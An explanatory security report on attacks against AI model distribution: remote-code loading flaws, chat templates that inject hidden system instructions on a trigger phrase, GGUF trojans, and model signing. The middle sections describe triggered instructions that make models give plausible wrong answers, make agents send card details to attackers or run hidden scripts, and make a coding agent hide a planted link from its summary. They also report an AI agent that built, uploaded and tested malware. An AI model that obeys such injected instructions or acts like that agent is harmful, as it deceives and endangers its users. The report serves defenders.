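Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It runs each model through a pipeline, an object that connects the model's parts, and a repository can supply its own pipeline code. The report *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) explains three flaws that let custom code run without the library's `trust_remote_code` option enabled.

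All three arose from where diffusers checked for custom code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* explains that the check was in the function that downloads a model, while a later step loaded the code. Any code that the check missed but the later step found could run.

| Flaw | How the code got past the check | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The loader ran a file named `None.py`, which the check ignored | 8.8 |
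| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the check and the main download | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The code came from a second repository, or the model from a local folder | 8.8 |

The first flaw was a small programming mistake. When a user didn't ask for a custom pipeline, that setting stayed at `None`, but the loader still added `.py` to it and looked for a file named `None.py`. An uploader could put harmful code in that file alongside a working pipeline, so the model would still load and produce images as usual.

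The second flaw depended on timing. Diffusers downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded everything else in a separate request. An attacker who controlled the repository could add custom code in between. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. For a repository with 10,000 first-time downloads a day, the average number of users inside that gap at any moment is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{86{,}400} \times 0.3 \approx 0.035$$

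so an attacker would have to switch the files about 29 times to catch one user on average. That is impractical for a little-known model but possible for a popular one. A user who already had all the files stored locally was safe from this flaw, because diffusers skipped the second request.

A GitHub user named Vancir reported three variants of the remaining flaw. In one, someone loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, but diffusers searched only the model's repository for custom code. In the other two, the model was in a local folder, so diffusers never called the download function and never reached the check.

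Version 0.38.0, released around 30 April 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. A public record of the timing flaw includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which lists a proof of concept but no attacks (GCVE, 2026).

Zaban and Shani reported a related weakness in Transformers that affects people who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases, the library reads the configuration from one version of a repository and the Python files from a newer one, so the repository's author could swap the code just after a user approves it. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the report. The remedy, which is included in the warning, is to pin the revision.

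### Metadata that names a Python function

Some libraries store a description of their objects with the model and rebuild the objects from it. Many use Hydra, a tool that Meta maintains. A Hydra description of the first layer in the thirteen-weight network could look like this:

```
_target_: torch.nn.Linear
in_features: 4
out_features: 2
```

Hydra imports the class that `_target_` names and calls it with the other values, which creates a layer with four inputs and two outputs. But `_target_` can name any callable, including a function that runs code or system commands. Plain text can therefore do much the same as pickle's `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` instructions.

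In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported this flaw in three libraries:

| Library | Purpose | Where the description was stored | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, from NVIDIA | Building many kinds of models | A settings file inside the `.nemo` archive | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS, from Salesforce | Forecasting from series of measurements | `config.json` | July 2025 |
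| FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | Encoding images | `config.json` or the safetensors header | June 2025 |

Uni2TS and FlexTok load their weights only from safetensors files. FlexTok could even read the description from `__metadata__`, the header entry for pairs of text strings. In that case, the safetensors library correctly returned the text, and FlexTok passed it to Hydra.

More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format, and the flaw had probably been in the library since 2020. Unit 42 found no attacks that used any of the three flaws. It also counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on the hub, nearly 50 of which use Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely if the description doesn't come from an untrusted file, so not all of them are necessarily vulnerable.

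Checking only the start of a name isn't enough. A library's own modules often import Python's operating system module, so a name that begins with `nemo` can still lead to a function that runs system commands. NeMo's fix checks the start of the name, imports the callable, then checks what it is and which module it came from. Hydra's developers instead chose a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 could easily get around. The developers warn in the documentation that the list is incomplete.

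### Memory errors in file readers

A program can also fail while reading the file, before it acts on the contents. FlexTok decoded its metadata with a Python function that can't run code, but according to Unit 42, malicious text can make that function use up the computer's memory or crash the program.

The consequences can be worse in C and C++, the languages of llama.cpp, because they don't automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. To read an array, a loader typically takes the number of elements from the file, multiplies it by the size of each element, reserves that much memory and copies the data. Suppose a file declares $2^{61}+4$ elements of eight bytes each. The total is

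$$8 \times (2^{61}+4) = 2^{64}+32$$

which doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 32. A careless loader would reserve 32 bytes and then copy far more, overwriting whatever came next in memory. An attacker who controls the extra bytes can sometimes use them to make the program run code.

An audit of safetensors found a less dangerous version of the same mistake. Loaders can avoid it by comparing each declared size with the size of the file before reserving memory, since a 4.4-gigabyte file can't hold $2^{61}$ elements. Users can only keep their software up to date and open unfamiliar files in isolation. A scan for dangerous callables won't find this kind of attack, because the file contains no dangerous callables.

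### What a chat template does

A language model processes a conversation as one sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. During training, the developer marks the parts of each conversation with special tokens, and the model learns to rely on them. The chat template adds the same markers when somebody uses the model.

Suppose the software developer's system message is "Answer briefly" and the user asks for the capital of Peru. The template puts the system message between a marker that opens the system's turn and a closing marker, and does the same for the user's question. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

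Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with loops, conditions and text operations. Templates use these features, for example, to describe the tools a model can call or to switch its step-by-step reasoning on and off. A template can be hundreds of lines long, so a few extra lines are easy to overlook.

Jinja2 templates can also run code. In 2024, the Python package llama-cpp-python rendered templates without a sandbox, so a hostile template could run any Python code on the computer. Version 0.2.72 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359. But a sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding ordinary text to the conversation, because that is what templates are for.

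### How well a hidden instruction works

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that add a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, the changed template produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} p + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the phrase}\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

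where $p$ is the attacker's instruction. It goes at the front as a system message, to which models give more weight than to a user's message. The weights don't change, so a comparison with the original model's weights would find nothing.

The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the changed one, both with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers.

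With the original template and no phrase, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the phrase or only the changed template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. With both, average accuracy fell to 14.8%, ranging from 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B. The wrong answers were fluent and believable, such as an incorrect year for Nikola Tesla's move to the United States.

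In another test, the instruction was to include an attacker's web address in the answer. About 90% of triggered answers contained the address in plain view. When instructed to, the models hid it in an invisible comment 81% of the time and included an encoded version about two thirds of the time. No model produced the address without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues also report that the attack works in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are inference engines (programs that run models). They compared the engines on only three of the 18 models, but the conclusion is still plausible because all four engines render the same template and pass the result to the model.

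The attack works because models are trained to follow system messages, and the changed template inserts one. The results therefore don't expose a weakness in any particular model. The attack would probably be more reliable on models that follow instructions better, although the study doesn't establish this.

### Agents that follow a changed template

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so a hidden instruction can make it do more than give a wrong answer. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted:

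| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8%. The paper describes the attack as reliable across both collections, but that description fits Mistral-8B much better than Qwen3-8B. The paper attributes Qwen3's low rate to how the model reasons, not to a safety feature. In about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks, Qwen3 concentrated on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it reached its token limit while reasoning. Neither is a deliberate refusal, so users shouldn't rely on either for protection.

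The collections' built-in defences mostly failed because they are designed to stop instructions hidden in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, and the template adds its text elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the model from completing any ordinary tasks.

The team also built two complete demonstrations with fake data. In one, a browser agent was buying goods from a test shop. When the payment form appeared, the agent sent the card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase normally. It did this in all four triggered trials. In the other, a coding agent added a link to an attacker's script to a web page after the developer asked it to make the project "production ready". It didn't mention the link in its summary.

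### Finding a changed template

A template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. The simplest check is to extract `tokenizer.chat_template` from a GGUF file and compare it with the template in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this. A difference doesn't prove an attack, because people also change templates to fix errors or add their own system message. But a condition that looks for a particular phrase in the user's message, followed by new instructions, is hard to explain as a legitimate change.

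A scanner could search for that combination automatically, although an attacker could disguise it, for instance by encoding the phrase. Another option is to log the full text the model receives, which shows the added instruction once the trigger has fired. A filter that reads only the user's message would miss that instruction.

Hugging Face could review each distinct template once instead of examining every file. In April 2026, it hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in them. One person spending ten minutes on each template could read them all in about 520 hours. After that, only new templates would need review.

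The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. That is a lot to expect of users, few of whom know that a model file contains a template. Several of the researchers' test files were later uploaded to Hugging Face, and its scanners didn't flag them.

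### The GGUF trojans of November 2026

Attackers were using modified templates by November 2026. On November 26, Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five harmful GGUF models from two accounts.

| Account | Models | What the files contained | What set off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Mir2k` | 2 | A Windows trojan after the last tensor, and a template that adds a command to the model's replies | The user runs the command |
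| `timdedid` | 3 | A template with a hidden instruction for agents | The words "What is" in the latest message |

A trojan is a harmful program disguised as or hidden in something useful. `Mir2k` put one at the end of each file, where loaders ignore it. The first file held an ordinary Windows program followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The program in the second file was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

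Loading the models did not start the trojan. The template included an instruction to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), `Mir2k` uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and added this instruction only on the 26th, by replacing the templates. Earlier downloads therefore contain the trojan without the command that starts it. Checking only the template in those files would have turned up nothing wrong, but comparing the calculated and actual file sizes would have revealed the extra bytes, which were there from the start.

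The trojan could copy passwords saved in the browsers Chrome, Edge and Brave, but it couldn't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes and monitored the screen and webcam. The trojan mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. It marked itself as a critical Windows process, so ending it crashed the computer. KIberblick advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer from the network and change their passwords on another computer.

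The `timdedid` templates added a false system instruction that told an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody has reported what the script did, because Düzgün couldn't obtain a copy.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown, and many of those who downloaded a file may never have run the command or given an agent access to PowerShell.

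Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF files. Five in the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted in April is about one in 36,000. The true rate is probably lower, because the number of GGUF repositories had likely grown by November. The scan also missed any harmful models that disappeared before it began.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day, KIberblick found that Ollama still offered one of the `timdedid` files as `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`, which had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the harmful file. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from others or from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

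Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, so it couldn't be relied on to find the trojans. One of the `Mir2k` models was, according to its name, a version with nine billion weights, which would take up about 5 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight.

### An AI agent that published its own keys

JFrog described another attack on 24 November 2026, in a post titled *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the post, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the harmful models. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

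The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, combined three methods of attack. Its `auto_map` field pointed to harmful Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and its chat template was written to escape the Jinja2 sandbox. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickles, and Transformers' sandbox blocks the template. But some servers render templates without a sandbox, and the `auto_map` files run for anyone who has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

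The code collected environment variables and credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The upload could look like normal use of Hugging Face to a network monitor.

Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the code ran on the computer that had created it and published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. The list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which imitates a trusted site to collect passwords.

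The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader responded. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name. This model contained no weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Anyone who opened the file list should still have been suspicious, because a model that supposedly had 7 billion weights had no weight file.

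Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from uploading to it. That would have stopped this code from sending anything out, even on a server with `trust_remote_code` turned on.

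## Signatures, manifests and what they prove

Weights and leftover metadata let a reader infer where a model came from. By signing the files, a maker can instead state the model's origin in a form others can check. A digital signature ties the files to whoever controls a particular key or account, and it stops matching if anyone later changes a file.

### Signing a model step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers a whole model with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. The process has five steps:

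1. The maker's software computes a hash of each file in the model's folder.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which the maker keeps secret.
4. The maker publishes the signature file, which also contains the manifest, alongside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

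In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends one manifest for the whole model. If a maker signed each file separately, a user could end up with new weights and an old tokenizer, both with valid signatures. CoSAI also advises checking the files both after download and immediately before loading, since they can change in between.

### An example with three files

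Suppose a maker signs a folder with three files. The hashes here are made up and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | `4be1…` |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `90c7…` |
| `model.safetensors` | `d25a…` |

Someone then changes one byte of the chat template, and its hash becomes `17fe…`. The signature still matches the manifest, but the template doesn't, so the whole model fails verification. Other changes have these results:

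| What an attacker does | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the template | Fails, because the template's hash differs |
| Adds a file named `None.py` | Fails, because the manifest doesn't list the file |
| Changes the template and its hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature doesn't match the manifest |
| Does the same and signs the new manifest with another key | Fails only if the user checks who signed |

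An added file can be dangerous even if all the others are intact, as the `None.py` flaw in diffusers showed. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change notes for the signing software, describe an option to ignore files the manifest doesn't list, which would let a folder with an added file pass verification.

Makers can also leave files out when they sign. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* leaves out `README.md`, and a maker could leave out the chat template in the same way. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a signature covers only some files, such as the weights, and the attacker changes a template the signature doesn't cover. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use prevents the attack.

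The verification software can fail too. Version 1.0.1 of the signing tool fixed a bug that made the command-line program report success after a failed check. An automated system that relied on that report would have accepted an altered model.

### Signing with an account

A thief who copies a maker's private key can sign harmful files in the maker's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by replacing the long-lived key with a temporary one. The maker logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the temporary key to that account. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures, for software of all kinds, within 13 months of its public release in 2021.

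Sigstore also records each signing in a public log from which no one can remove entries. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user's software checks that the signature is in the log. Someone who takes over a maker's account can still produce a valid signature. That signature will appear in the log, but the maker has to check the log to notice it.

To verify a model, the user has to enter the expected account and login provider. These details should come from somewhere other than the model's own page, because an impostor could put a false account name there.

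A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are safe. The account `Mir2k` could have signed its GGUF trojans, and they would have passed verification. A maker can also sign a model with a false `base_model` field. CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by a named party, whom users can stop trusting if the claim proves false. The risk of losing that trust deters a company with a reputation, but not someone with a throwaway account.

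### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which includes Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. Users check that model's signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but not that the weights match Meta's release.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using an IBM address and IBM's own login service. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. PyPI (2026) lists a preview version of the signing tool that Red Hat released in April.

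OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's model hub, among the hubs with OMS signing, but the system it describes there is a prototype. In that design, the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes no effort from the uploader, but it relies on the hub to identify people correctly. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if the hub can't sign on the maker's behalf and the user checks the signature.

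These examples don't show what share of public models are signed, and a signature protects only those who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, found that checking signatures at download was still a manual step.

### Hub hashes, pinned commits and account names

Most users have to rely on weaker links between a file and its maker:

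| Link | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The file hash that a hub displays | A damaged download, or a copy that someone altered elsewhere | A replacement on the hub itself, which gets a new hash |
| A pinned commit | Later changes to any file in the repository | Anything already wrong in the pinned version |
| A verified account name | An impostor with a similar name | An upload with a stolen access token |
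| A signature on the whole model | Any later change, wherever the copy came from | Harmful or false content that the signer included |

A commit is a saved version of a repository, with an ID that depends on its contents. Pinning a commit would have only partly protected against `Mir2k`, because the first version of each file had a clean template but already contained the trojan.

A user can choose a model from a verified account, which gives some evidence of who uploaded it, and pin a commit so that later changes don't reach them. Neither step helps much with a copy from another website unless the user compares the copy's hashes with those on the maker's page.

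### Bills of materials for AI

A manifest lists a model's files but not what went into making them. A bill of materials can record that, as a machine-readable list of a product's components and their origins. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, first described ordinary software and now also cover AI models. CycloneDX can list a component's ancestors and, in its model card section, the training datasets. SPDX uses named relationships, such as `descendantOf` for a parent model, `trainedOn` for data and `usesTool` for tools.

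In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from the security organisation OWASP. The tool collects information from each repository and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.7.

Even 54 overstates how much these bills reveal about a model's origin. The category averages add up as follows:

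| Category | Average points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format's version | 20.0 | 20 |
| Metadata, such as the supplier | 8.0 | 20 |
| Basic facts, such as the name and licence | 16.4 | 20 |
| Model card, including datasets and limitations | 5.9 | 30 |
| Links to other sources | 6.8 | 10 |

The total is 57 before the tool deducts points for missing important fields. More than a third of it comes from required fields, which the tool filled in for every model. Licences appeared in 73% of the bills, datasets in 39% and links to a paper in 13.5%. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The study gives no figure for how many bills name a base model.

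Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps may come from how the tool extracts information. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, even though many model cards have a section on it.

A bill of materials generated this way also repeats whatever the uploader wrote, so it can't confirm a stated parent model. A maker who writes the bill during training can record more and sign the result. The same kind of signed file can hold a manifest, a bill of materials or a record of how the model was built, as ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's page.

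### Manifests from training to deployment

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one use of manifests. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4 models to solve planning and scheduling problems, and each stage of the work wrote a manifest as soon as it finished. One copy stayed with the files the stage produced, and another went to a central registry.

| Stage | How its manifest links back |
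|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on specialist text | It records the settings and the folder for the checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | The folder it loaded from matches the folder where pretraining saved |
| Conversion to Hugging Face's file layout | It names the training run, checkpoint folder and training step |
| Deployment on a server | It reads the conversion manifest from the weight folder |
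| Evaluation | It refers to the deployment manifest, if the tester supplies one |

The system keeps a model's identity separate from the server's name and address, because the team can serve new weights under the same name. It also labels the strength of each link between stages. A link is `exact_manifest` if one stage read the previous stage's manifest, `path_match` if only the folder paths agree, and `missing` if there isn't enough information.

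One of the project's main results depends on the link between pretraining and fine-tuning, which is only a `path_match`. On one test, the original model scored 48.73% after fine-tuning, while the further-pretrained checkpoint scored 59.39%. The comparison holds only if the second run loaded that checkpoint, and the paths would still match if somebody had overwritten the files in the folder.

The system's description mentions no hashes or signatures. The manifests can help an honest team trace a result or find the cause of a fault, but an outsider has to trust that nobody edited them. The team can also register old runs afterwards, but those records are weaker because they weren't made at the time of the run. Adding each checkpoint's hash to the next stage's manifest, and signing every manifest, would fix most of these problems. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it one level above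 basic signing.

### Quantised copies

Many people run a GGUF copy of a model that someone other than its maker has compressed. Compression changes the bytes, so the maker's signature doesn't cover the copy. The person who compressed it can sign it, but that shows only who published it. To check that the copy was made from the original, a user would have to repeat the compression and compare the results.

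Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to rebuild a file exactly. Their criteria made this almost certain by requiring details of how the compression software was built, which GGUF has no field for. Model cards can hold these details, but only 19 named the release of llama.cpp, and none gave the compiler or processor type.

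Their attempts to rebuild files are more informative. They took eight files from four repositories by one publisher and followed the information on the model cards. Only one file came out with identical tensors. They then supplied two missing details:

- **The number type of each tensor.** The cards gave only a general label, such as `Q4_K_M`, so Liu and Tsai took the full list from the file's header.
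- **The rounding method.** To calculate $a \times b + c$, some processors round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. The tiny difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights.

With both details, seven of the eight files matched on one common type of processor and five matched on another. Turning off the single-rounding method made results agree across computers in most tests, with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, this was still a proposed change to llama.cpp.

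Liu and Tsai also recalculated the importance matrix, which guides the compression, from the publisher's sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A manifest for a compressed model therefore needs the hash of the exact matrix used, and the publisher has to share the matrix file.

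Accepting a near match would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, normal differences between computers could hide about two million small, evenly spread changes. They also changed the numbers for a single token, keeping each edit too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

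Even an exact match doesn't make the copy safe. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody compresses them. Anyone who repeated the compression honestly would get the same harmful file.
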